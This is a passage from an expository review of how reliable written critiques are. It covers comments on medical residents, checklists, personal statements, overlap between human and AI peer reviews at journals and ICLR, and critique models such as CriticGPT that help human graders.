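| First three only | 0.66 and 0.60 | 0.80 and 0.75 | 0.89 and 0.86 |

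Two readers who did not know the residents could therefore use three short comments per resident to produce a ranking reliable enough, by the usual conventions, for important decisions. Less experienced readers did about as well. In *Cracking the code* (2017), 12 second-year residents ranked 48 first-year residents from an earlier year using the comments written about them. The reliability was 0.56 for one reader and 0.84 for four, and the second-year residents' rankings correlated at 0.90 with those of faculty members. That is about the highest correlation possible given the noise in the two sets of rankings, so both groups seem to have interpreted the comments the same way.

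But all the readers of a resident's file saw the same comments, just as psychiatrists who rescore a recorded interview all hear the same answers. These coefficients therefore don't measure whether other supervisors would have written something different about the resident. This may be why the readers agreed nearly as well on three comments as on a full year of them. More comments should give a better picture of the resident, but they don't necessarily make it easier for readers to agree.

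Ginsburg and her co-authors also compared rankings based on the first three comments with those based on the full year, and found correlations of 0.66 and 0.63 in the two cohorts. These correlations are inflated because the full year includes the first three comments. Suppose each resident had eight reports and the supervisors' opinions had nothing in common. The average of the first three opinions would still correlate at √(3/8), or 0.61, with the average of all eight. Noise among the readers would lower this to about 0.53. The observed correlations are higher, which suggests that supervisors agreed to some extent, but the evidence is weak because each cohort had fewer than 50 residents.

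### Comments compared with scores

The numerical scores on the same reports were at least as stable as the comments. The correlations between the first three reports and the full year were 0.76 and 0.63 for the scores, with the same overlap. *Numbers Encapsulate, Words Elaborate* (Ginsburg, Watling and colleagues, 2021) nonetheless cites a finding that comments are more reliable than scores and require less data. This comparison is probably biased against the scores, because disagreement between supervisors counts as error when researchers calculate the reliability of scores across rotations, but not when several readers rank the same comments. A fairer test would divide each resident's comments into two sets written by different supervisors and have different readers rank each set.

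It is also unclear how much the comments add to the scores. An earlier study by Ginsburg, Eva and Regehr examined 903 reports on 63 residents. Sherbino's summary of it, in *Assessment Literature (from the last 12 months) that every CE should read*, gives the scores a reliability of about 0.5 over nine rotations. Scores from the first two years correlated at about 0.4 with third-year scores, and at about 0.6 with a ranking of the third-year residents from best to worst. The comments did not improve prediction, although the researchers saw a lot of "signal" in them. The rating form had 19 elements, but two broad factors, clinical knowledge and skill with people, accounted for about two-thirds of the variance.

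Comments may be more useful for identifying exceptional cases than for ranking everyone. Ginsburg, Watling and colleagues cite studies in which comments identified struggling residents earlier than scores did, or changed promotion decisions when committees read them alongside the scores. Comments can also describe unprofessional behavior that no item on the form covers. A comment that mattered for only one resident would barely affect a correlation calculated across all of them. However, the changed decisions may not have been better, and showing that they were would require following the residents afterwards.

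### Checklists and global ratings

Medical schools also test clinical skills at a series of stations, each with its own task, such as stitching a wound on a model. An examiner can score the performance with a checklist, marking each step as done or not done. Or the examiner can use a global rating scale to judge the whole performance, or a few broad aspects of it, on several levels. A global rating scale sets the possible ratings, but the examiner decides what counts as good work.

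*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies that used both tools in simulations, with 1,819 trainees in total. The checklists had 19 items on average and the global scales had six. Their scores correlated at 0.76. The table gives the average reliabilities.

| | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
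| Consistency between items | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Consistency between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Fixing the steps in advance hardly improved agreement, since a difference of 0.03 is well within the margin of error. Global ratings did better in the other two rows partly because of how the tools work. Nearly all the studies with several stations used the same global scale at each one but a new checklist for each task, so the checklist scores would be expected to vary more. The examiner's overall impression may also influence every item on a global scale, which would raise consistency without adding information.

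In 39 of the 45 studies, the same person completed both the checklist and the global rating. Marking 19 steps could make an examiner's overall impression more systematic, so the checklist might account for some of the global ratings' reliability. *The risks of thoroughness* reports a test that avoids this problem. In it, 96 medical students went through the same eight stations, and examiners scored 39 of them with checklists and 57 with only one global rating per station. The global ratings were about as reliable as the checklists, so their reliability does not seem to depend on completing a checklist first.

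The agreement figures in the review are probably too high for both tools. Many of the studies deliberately mixed beginners with advanced trainees, and a wide spread of skill inflates reliability coefficients. Almost all the tasks were also technical, and examiners might agree less about how well a trainee explains a diagnosis than about whether a trainee tied a knot.

### What a checklist can miss about an expert

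Examiners can easily agree on a checklist score that misses what makes somebody an expert. Suppose a checklist gives one mark for each of 20 questions a candidate should ask a patient with chest pain. A beginner who asks all 20 in order gets full marks, even without understanding the answers. An experienced doctor might notice something in the second answer, ask three pointed questions that are not on the list, and reach the right diagnosis with a score of 8. Two examiners would easily agree on both scores. A global rating lets them give credit for the unlisted questions, but only if they know enough medicine to see why the doctor asked them.

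Checklists can also miss dangerous work. In *Assessment of Technical Competence for Central Venous Catheterization*, Ma (2014) studied trainees inserting a catheter into a large vein in a simulation. The global ratings separated into two dimensions, technical ability and safety. Scores on both checklists tested correlated positively with technical ability but negatively with safety, and some trainees with high checklist scores were incompetent. The checklists were worse at failing incompetent trainees than at passing competent ones. Similarly, the file-upload function passed four of its five fixed questions but still let users overwrite each other's files. But the safety ratings were themselves examiners' judgments, so the negative correlation does not by itself prove that the checklists were wrong.

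These failures are less common than medical educators used to think. The belief that checklists cannot detect growing expertise came mainly from a study of two psychiatry stations. In 2019, Wood and Pugh tested this belief on 27 stations with internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Checklist scores and global ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, and only the global ratings rose at one. Ilgen and colleagues likewise found that the two tools usually distinguished levels of training about equally well, but when one did better, it was typically the global rating.

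A good checklist therefore captures much of what residents learn. But fourth-year residents are still in training, and the argument about skipped steps applies most strongly to doctors with many more years of practice, whom Wood and Pugh did not test. A checklist can also guide an examiner who barely knows the task, whereas a global rating depends on the examiner's own expertise. Deciding which steps belong on the checklist still takes expertise, though.

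### Personal statements as text and as numbers

Reliable comments can still mislead if the reader gives them too much weight. Niessen, Kausel and Neumann (2022), in *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction*, tested whether people give more weight to information told as a story than to a rating of the same information. They asked 68 first-year psychology students to predict the first-year grades of earlier applicants to their program and whether each would drop out. For each applicant, the student saw a high school average, an admission test score, and either the applicant's personal statement of about 250 words, the student's own rating of it from about a week earlier, or another student's rating of it. Each student made predictions for ten applicants in each of these three formats.

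The researchers accurately told the students that the school average and test score were good predictors and that the statement was a poor one. The correlation with first-year grades was about 0.47 for school averages, about 0.41 for test scores and only 0.06 for ratings of the statements. The table shows how the students used this information. Each weight is one predictor's share of the influence that all three had on the students' predictions.

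| | Statement as text | Own rating | Another student's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on statement, predicting grades | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Weight on statement, predicting dropout | 17% | 6% | 6% |
| Accuracy for grades (correlation) | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy for dropout (correlation) | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The students found the full text more informative than the ratings and gave it more weight, and most preferred it for future decisions. But their confidence did not differ significantly for grades, and for dropout they were slightly less confident with the text than with the ratings. This does not fit the theory that a coherent story makes people overconfident.

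The text's effect on accuracy is uncertain. Students predicted grades less accurately with the text, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers removed outliers. They saw no error in the outlying data and call the result inconclusive. The applicants whose statements the students read in full happened to be easier to predict, since a formula using the same information would have reached 0.53 for them, compared with 0.49 and 0.51 for the applicants in the other two formats. The students fell 0.15 short of the formula with the text but only 0.06 or 0.07 short with the ratings, which also suggests that the text did harm. For predictions of dropout, accuracy did not differ consistently between the formats.

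The experiment may understate the harm that stories do in practice. Employers are seldom warned that a cover letter is nearly worthless. The students also had to rate each statement before making a prediction from it, which added structure to a condition meant to be open-ended. Even so, Niessen and colleagues found no benefit from the text. This does not conflict with the ranking studies, because the supervisors were describing work they had supervised, while an applicant's account of their motivation contained almost no information about later grades.

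### When comments can be trusted

All the comments in the ranking studies came from physicians who had supervised the resident during a rotation. None of the studies varied the writers' expertise, so they do not show whether comments from less expert observers would be as useful. Comments can also reproduce bias against women and underrepresented minorities, as Ginsburg, Watling and colleagues warn. If several supervisors describe women as less confident than men for the same work, readers may agree perfectly on a ranking that is unfair to them.

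Assessors can miss part of the work even when they watch it, and reading their comments more carefully cannot recover what they did not see. In Ma's catheter research, 94% of the videos did not fully show how the trainee handled the sterile drape, and in about half of these cases the omission was thought to matter for the rating.

The number of comments is another limit. The ranking studies always used at least three comments per resident, written after month-long rotations. Many residency programs now ask supervisors to comment on a single task, alongside a rating of how much supervision the resident needed. Ginsburg, Watling and colleagues describe these comments as "more like a text message than a story" and urge caution in applying the earlier results to them. A critique of one AI-written program also concerns a single piece of work, though it can be much longer. Collecting more comments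 may not help if their quality falls. In two Canadian studies the paper cites, residents said the number of required assessments had turned the process into box-ticking.

Readers also need to know how supervisors write. Supervisors often avoid plain criticism, and the residents in *Cracking the code* attributed this to lack of time, discomfort and the permanence of written records. An outsider might take "solid" as praise, but an experienced reader knows that better residents get stronger words. The internists in the Toronto study came from other programs, so the conventions must be fairly general, at least within Canadian internal medicine, unless the internists picked up the program's habits by reading 15 or 16 files together. Ginsburg and colleagues doubt this because the supervisors' styles differed so much, but they did not test readers on one file at a time. Ranking also hides differences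 in severity between readers, since two readers could produce the same order while disagreeing about whether the last resident is safe to practice.

A comment's meaning can also depend on its purpose, so the same words can mean different things on an assessment form and in a reference letter. A supervisor who writes both to help a resident improve and to inform a promotion committee may soften criticism that the committee needs. Ginsburg, Watling and colleagues suggest asking for two separate comments, one to justify the rating and one to coach the resident, and hiding the coaching comment from the committee. They expect supervisors to be more candid if a criticism cannot keep the resident from being promoted. But they also cite evidence that telling people a comment is for feedback has little effect on what they write, so the coaching comment would actually have to be kept from the committee.

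## Whether two reviewers find the same problems

A critique of a finished piece of work mostly lists particular problems, unlike comments on a trainee, which describe a person. The critique can therefore be treated as a sample of the problems in the work, and low overlap between reviewers is normal when there are many problems and nobody lists them all. Suppose a scientific paper has 30 problems that a competent referee might raise, and each referee reports nine of them at random. A second referee would repeat about 30% of the first one's criticisms, and three referees would find about 20 of the 30 problems between them. If all three reported the same nine problems, they would agree perfectly, but the second and third reports would add no new problems.

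### Human referees

Gusev (2026) cites in *Twice-Told Critiques* a 1990 study by Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg, in which two referees of the same paper usually made no criticism in common. Psychometric researchers have tended to treat such low agreement as a serious fault in peer review. Lee objects in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* that some of the disagreement may be appropriate. For example, an editor might choose one referee for the statistics and another for the chemistry, and would gain little if both wrote the same report.

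This defense works less well for verdicts, because a conference has to accept or reject each paper. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tested its verdicts in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees independently review about 10% of the submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. In 2014, one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the other accepted, and the two disagreed on about 26% of all the papers they both reviewed. In 2021, the figures were 50.6% and about 23%.

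These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. If the committees had chosen at random, each would have rejected about three-quarters of the other's choices, compared with the half that the real committees rejected. Cohen's kappa is about 0.33 for 2014 and 0.35 for 2021, so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by much. The experiments don't show whether the committees noticed different problems or weighed the same ones differently. To find out, researchers have to compare the criticisms one by one.

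### Rating 2,960 criticisms

Kim and colleagues did this for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They split the reports from up to three human referees per paper into individual criticisms. They also had three AI models review the same manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files, any submitted code, and web search. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating the resulting 2,960 criticisms, with each scientist assigned papers close to their own specialty.

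The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated it as significant (2), marginally significant (1) or not significant (0). If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, significant and well supported. The scientists also named the best and worst human referee for each paper. The percentages and significance scores in the table are averages over papers. The last column counts individual ratings, so criticisms rated by two scientists are counted twice.

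| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive | Fully positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% | 544 of 1,139 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% | 244 of 833 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% | 259 of 442 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% | 260 of 475 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% | 236 of 460 |

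All three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. GPT-5.2's composite score was significantly higher than the top-rated human's, and the other two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from that human's. All three models scored clearly higher than the lowest-rated human.

These rates overstate the models' performance, though. The researchers told the models to report at most five problems, starting with the most serious, and to leave out minor ones. The human referees had no such limit and wrote 8.8 criticisms on average, compared with 4.2 for the models. The limit seems likely to have raised the models' scores, since a referee who also mentions typos will have a lower share of significant criticisms. Kim and colleagues instead describe it as a stricter bar for the models. By count, the top-rated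 human made about twice as many fully positive criticisms as any of the models. The models also had to support each criticism with quotations and comments in a fixed format. This made it easy for the scientists to tell which criticisms came from an AI, and it may have made the evidence look stronger.

A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms, which shows how reliable the ratings are.

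| Judgment | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Enough evidence or not | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Gwet's AC1 also corrects for chance agreement, but it assumes that little agreement arises by chance when nearly all the answers are the same. Kim and colleagues prefer it for that reason. It correctly shows that the scientists seldom disagreed, but this is mostly because they rated the great majority of criticisms as correct. Kappa is more informative about whether they agreed on which criticisms were wrong, and they mostly did not. For criticisms by human referees, the kappa for correctness was only 0.12. If both scientists used the verdict "incorrect" equally often, then when one called a referee's criticism incorrect, the other agreed about one time in five. For the models' criticisms,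 kappa was 0.47 and the second scientist agreed slightly more than half the time. The averages in the first table are based on hundreds of ratings and are fairly stable, but one scientist's verdict on one criticism is weak evidence of whether that criticism is correct.

### Why 3% and 26% describe the same reports

Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as the same only if they concerned the same part of the paper and said the same thing about it. For example, two graders of the file-upload function might both point to the line that builds the storage path, but one objects that a user could overwrite other people's files and the other that the code crashes if the folder doesn't exist. Under this rule, those would count as different criticisms even though they concern the same line.

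The researchers had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms, then corrected the results for its error rate, which they estimated from 164 hand-labeled pairs. The criticisms matched in 3.4% of pairs from two different human referees, 20.9% of pairs from two different AI models, and 5.1% of pairs from one human and one model.

The human figure is uncertain. GPT-5.4 reported matches in about 6% of the human pairs, but it also wrongly matched about 3% of pairs that were actually different, so roughly half of the human matches must have been errors. The 95% interval for the human figure is 0 to 7.7%, compared with 16.2% to 25.4% for the models. The models' criticisms clearly overlapped more than the humans' did, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

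One human referee repeated 25.8% of another's criticisms. This is compatible with the 3.4%, which is a share of all possible pairs of criticisms rather than of one referee's criticisms. Suppose two reports have nine criticisms each, and two criticisms in one report each have a counterpart in the other. Then 2 of the 9 criticisms match, or 22%, but only 2 of the 81 possible pairs do, or 2.5%. Even identical reports would match in only 9 of the 81 pairs, or 11%.

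The limit of five criticisms therefore affects the comparison, because shorter reports have higher pair percentages even when reviewers agree no more. With four criticisms per report, even identical reports would match in only 4 of 16 pairs, or 25%. Multiplying each percentage by the average report length roughly corrects for this and gives the average number of matches for each criticism in another reviewer's report. That number is about 0.3 for humans (0.034 × 8.8) and about 0.9 for the models (0.209 × 4.2). By this measure, the models overlapped about three times as much as the humans, rather than six times.

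Even the threefold gap may be partly due to the five-criticism limit, because reviewers who report only the most serious problems are more likely to choose the same ones. The limit also hid some of what the models could find. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit to 15 in a later test with GPT-5.4, the model wrote 7.4 criticisms per paper instead of 3.6 and found 42% of the human referees' fully positive criticisms instead of 27%. The share of the model's criticisms that an AI grader rated as fully positive did not fall. Kim and colleagues did not report how much different models' criticisms overlap at the higher limit.

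### What one more reviewer adds

About 26% of the models' criticisms did not appear in any human report on the same paper. The scientists rated 82% of these as correct and 48% as fully positive. AI reports averaged 4.2 criticisms each, so they made about one criticism per report that no human made, and about one every two reports that was also rated fully positive.

Kim and colleagues also calculated what criticisms authors would receive if models replaced some of their referees, using the 53 papers with complete data for three human and three AI reviewers. A criticism is "unshared" if no other reviewer on the panel made it.

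| Panel | All criticisms | Not fully positive | Unshared | Unshared and fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans and one AI | 21.4 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human and two AIs | 17.1 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

They recommend two humans and one AI for venues that want to keep today's level of useful feedback, since this panel matches three humans in the last column and gives authors less to read. But the last column is a poor measure of how much a panel finds, because it excludes any problem that two or more reviewers report. Removing a reviewer can even raise the count, since a problem that only that reviewer and one other had reported is then counted as unshared. The tie at 3.9 therefore does not prove that the AI found as many new problems as the third human.

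The measure also exaggerates the weakness of the all-AI panel. The panel's three reviewers made 7.5 fully positive criticisms per paper, of which 5.7 were shared. If two or three reviewers made each shared criticism, those 5.7 cover two or three separate problems, and the panel found about four or five useful problems per paper. The same calculation gives six to eight for three humans. So the AI panel probably found around 60% as many useful problems as the human panel, not less than half, and made half as many criticisms to do so.

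### Rising overlap at a machine learning conference

Human referees now often use LLMs themselves, so their reports may be becoming more alike. Gusev looked for this in 299,168 reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews, and in smaller sets from other conferences and journals. GPT-6 Luna listed the problems that each review raised and then grouped those that were the same. For two reviews A and B of one paper, the overlap coefficient is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list:

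o(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|).

If one review raises eight problems, another raises five, and they share one, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews became public in November 2026. From 2020 to 2025 it had stayed between about 9% and 11%. However, those earlier figures come from final reviews, while the later ones come from reviews still under discussion.

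A third review of the same paper therefore adds less than it used to. The table shows Gusev's averages for groups of three reviews. The third row and the percentages are calculated from the other figures.

| Problems per paper | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in one review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Shared by two given reviews | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Shared by all three | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| New in the third review | 6.12 (85%) | 5.46 (75%) |
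| Different problems in all three | 19.92 | 18.98 |

In 2026, the third review raised an average of 7.20 problems, sharing 0.61 with the first review and 0.61 with the second. Subtracting both overlaps removes the 0.14 problems common to all three reviews twice, so 0.14 is added back once: 7.20 − 0.61 − 0.61 + 0.14 = 6.12 problems that only the third review raised. In 2027, the same calculation gives 7.31 − 1.10 − 1.10 + 0.35 = 5.46, so about three-quarters of the problems in the third review were still new. Gusev did not check how many of them were correct.

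The rise does not seem to be an artifact of the model that did the counting. Three other LLMs repeated the whole procedure on a sample of papers, and each found a larger rise than GPT-6 Luna did on the same sample (8 to 10 points, compared with 7). GPT-6 Luna also found 96.7% of the criticisms that Kim and colleagues had marked by hand in 218 reviews. But nobody has compared its grouping of problems with human judgments, so all four models could make the same error in that step.

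It is harder to tell how much of the rise is due to LLMs. Gusev ran MELD, a detector of LLM-written text, on every review, with a threshold that flags one in a thousand reviews from before 2023. It flagged 45% of the 2026 reviews and 63% of the 2027 reviews. In papers with at least two flagged and two unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews overlapped with each other 4.5 points more than the unflagged ones did, on average over the two years. Gusev tested three other explanations for this gap.

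- **Shared style.** Reviews in the same LLM style might be easier to match. GPT-6 Luna rewrote pairs of older human reviews from an outline of their points, which raised their overlap by only 0.9 points. Polishing the language raised it by 0.5.
- **The kind of reviewer MELD flags.** MELD might flag people who make common criticisms with or without an LLM. Among reviews from before ChatGPT, however, those with high MELD scores overlapped no more than the rest, and in 2020 they overlapped less.
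- **Errors peculiar to MELD.** A second detector, GigaCheck, gave a gap of 5.4 points. But it flagged only 17% of the 2027 reviews, about the same share as in 2026, so the true number of LLM-written reviews is unknown.

Overlap between reviews that MELD did not flag also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev attributes 3.7 points of the total 9.3-point rise to this general increase and the other 5.6 to flagged reviews, but calls the split an accounting exercise, not an estimate of what LLMs caused. MELD misses about 60% of human reviews that an LLM has polished. It also cannot detect when a referee asks an LLM for criticisms and writes them up in their own words.

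Another possible cause is the review form. In 2023, ICLR's form had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, so every referee had to comment on the same topics. When Gusev recounted without that field, overlap fell by 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 points when he deleted a different field from the 2024 reviews. Fixed questions therefore increased overlap slightly. For 2027, ICLR replaced the "weaknesses" field with one for "critical weaknesses", which may have led referees to focus on the same major problems. Gusev did not test this change. The number of problems per review did not fall, which suggests that referees were not just listing the most serious few, but the new wording could still explain part of the rise.

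### Repeated critiques from one model

Adding a reviewer could also mean running the same model again. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model critiques of 1,227 photographs from a Reddit forum where people ask for feedback on their pictures. Each photograph had critiques from three people, and each model wrote three more. The researchers turned every critique into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical. When seven models wrote their three critiques in separate runs, the average similarity between a model's critiques of the same photograph ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 0.44 between the three people's critiques.

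The critiques from a single model were thus close to duplicates in meaning, even when the wording differed. One reason is that the models covered almost everything each time. With the standard prompt, more than 97% of their critiques mentioned composition, compared with 48% of the human ones, and they also mentioned most other aspects far more often. Human critiques had more room to differ because each covered fewer aspects. Telling a model to write three different critiques in one response reduced the similarity to between 0.60 and 0.79, so some of the repetition came from rerunning the same prompt, not from an inability to make other points.

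The researchers compared one model with three different people and did not ask any one person to critique the same photograph three times. Embeddings also reflect style and general topic, so two critiques can have similar embeddings without making the same point. When the researchers gave the models the wrong photograph, their critiques were still fairly similar to the human critiques of the right one (about 0.5, compared with about 0.6 when the models saw the right photograph).

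The same caution applies to other research on scientific reviews. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers assess 60 ICLR papers and found an average similarity of 0.88 between AI reviews of the same paper, compared with 0.81 between human reviews. But Gusev found that the embedding similarity of ICLR reviews hardly changed between 2026 and 2027, while the share of problems they had in common nearly doubled.

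Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers reuse stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. If two models ask nearly every author for more detail, their agreement on one paper is no evidence that it lacks detail. But Gusev found that real ICLR reviews of different papers had almost no problems in common, so a stock phrase can still introduce a specific criticism.

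The variety of critiques depends heavily on how developers build the reviewer. On the diversity measure in *ScholarPeer* (2026), human committees scored 0.43, models fine-tuned to write reviews scored 0.01 to 0.02, and the paper's own system scored 0.31. That system searches the literature and generates questions before it writes, so each run can follow a different path. By contrast, *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that models trained on AI-written reviews produced more uniform reviews of the same paper, though it cautions that more varied reviews are not necessarily better. Wu and colleagues found that repeated runs of their security scanner can also differ a lot when there is more to search.

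### Checking each criticism

Three human referees who share few criticisms can give an author more useful points than three models that share most of theirs, provided the unshared criticisms are correct. In the data from Kim and colleagues, 84.4% of the models' criticisms that matched a human one were correct, compared with 81.8% of those that did not, and the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping only the criticisms made by both a human and a model would have discarded many good ones and improved accuracy very little.

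Anyone who searches a paper carefully can catch a reviewer's false claim that something is missing from it. In a review of a paper on future air pollution in China, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the authors had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. A scientist rejected this by pointing to the lines of the manuscript that described the correction. In 37 comments, scientists complained that a model had made this kind of error.

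More often, the problem was a lack of knowledge about the field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because the research center CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to release them. Checking whether the details were missing would not have shown that the criticism was irrelevant, and a reader from another field might have thought the omission was a serious flaw.

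A criticism that only one reviewer makes can also be the most valuable. When reviewing a paper about simulating electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared the central formula with the code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The scientist was impressed and admitted that they don't usually read the code because it takes too long.

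Kim and colleagues also tested whether an AI could do the checking. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists' ratings about as often as the scientists agreed with one another: 88% of the time on correctness, 57% on significance and 86% on evidence. The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to remove every criticism that it did not rate fully positive. For panels of three humans, this cut the number of criticisms that the scientists had not rated fully positive from 14.6 to 5.3 per paper, but it also removed about half of the unshared criticisms that they had rated fully positive, reducing them from 3.9 to 1.9 per paper.

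For some claims, a test can replace the checker's opinion. A grader who suspects that an upload function lets one user overwrite another's files can upload a file with a crafted name and check whether it does. The result is equally good evidence whether one reviewer or ten raised the problem. Few criticisms of scientific papers can be settled this way. For instance, it takes judgment to decide whether a sample is too small for its field, and the person or model checking that criticism needs to know the field at least as well as the reviewer.

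## Written critiques as help for a grader

A grader who reads a critique still has to reach a verdict, such as a score or a choice between two answers. A critique can improve the verdict by pointing out a flaw the grader would have missed, or make it worse by describing a flaw that isn't there. Researchers have often measured how many flaws graders list with and without help, which is easier than measuring whether their verdicts improve. That number can rise even while verdicts get worse, because graders may copy false claims along with true ones.

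### Summaries with planted flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to write and criticize summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The models learned both tasks by imitating human-written examples. Labelers then searched summaries of long passages for flaws. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

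Labelers who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws. On model-written summaries, they found something to criticize in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for those working alone, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. They might simply have accepted bad suggestions, since they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and record what the flaw was. The writers later judged whether labelers had found it and whether their other criticisms were valid.

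| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Critiques helped labelers find more flaws, and the extra criticisms were about as accurate as the ones labelers made alone. Labelers with critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

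The evidence about verdicts is weaker. Before this experiment, the same team had asked labelers to choose the better of two summaries, and used the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people made a single labeler significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques gave only a small improvement that was within the noise. This standard may have hidden some of the benefit, because if all five people miss a flaw, a labeler who notices it because of a critique and chooses the other summary is marked wrong.

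### Detecting a flaw and stating it

A model may detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues tested this by sampling two answers to the same question and choosing between them in two ways. In one, they took the answer the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how serious each criticism was, and they took the answer with the less serious criticism. If choosing by ratings yields better answers than choosing by critiques, the model is detecting something it doesn't state in its critiques.

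For summaries, the ratings picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap showed no sign of closing in larger models. The ratings also did better on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and on a reading test. Unstated flaws may explain only part of the gap for summaries. The researchers suggest that a model might also lower its rating just because it recognizes the writing style of a labeler whose summaries are often poor.

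In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, another OpenAI team (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) later found that critiques can also contain information that a rating lacks. They trained models to classify programs by whether somebody had inserted a bug, and separately trained a code critic called CriticGPT. In the tenth of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still identified the bug about 54% of the time. An overseer may therefore learn more from a score and a critique together than from either one alone.

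### Training CriticGPT on inserted bugs

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of ChatGPT's code. It quotes a piece of the code and comments on what is wrong with it. In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside the directory "/safedir", but it just checked that the path started with that name. CriticGPT wrote that a user could get past the check with a similarly named directory, a flaw much like the one in the file-upload function. It also exaggerated the severity of other issues in the same code.

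The training had four steps.

1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors had access to an existing critic and had to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not enforce this strictly.
2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own description. They rated each on seven-point scales for whether it mentioned the inserted bug, missed any clear and severe problem, contained a nitpick, contained an invented problem, and was concise. They also rated how good it was overall relative to the others.
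3. A reward model, which is a model trained to predict human ratings, learned to predict the overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The researchers also added a search when they used the critic. A program forces the critic to start quoting the code, which makes it comment on another passage. It samples four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and samples four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 28 candidates, and the program chooses the one with the highest value of

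reward-model score + m × number of quoted passages.

The number m is the bonus a critique receives for each passage it quotes, so a larger m favors longer critiques. If a critique with two quoted passages scores 1.0 before this bonus and one with five scores 0.4, the shorter one wins by 1.2 to 0.9 when m is 0.1, but the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6 when m is 0.3.

### Preferred critiques and lowered ratings

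McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who had written them. For bugs that ChatGPT had made, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of cases. For inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time. When reviewers edited CriticGPT's critique, raters preferred the result to an unassisted review in 60% of cases, so editing did not make the critiques more popular than CriticGPT's own.

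These percentages measure which critiques raters preferred, not whether the critiques improved anyone's verdict on the code. Another experiment came closer to measuring that. CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Whenever it reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer again with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

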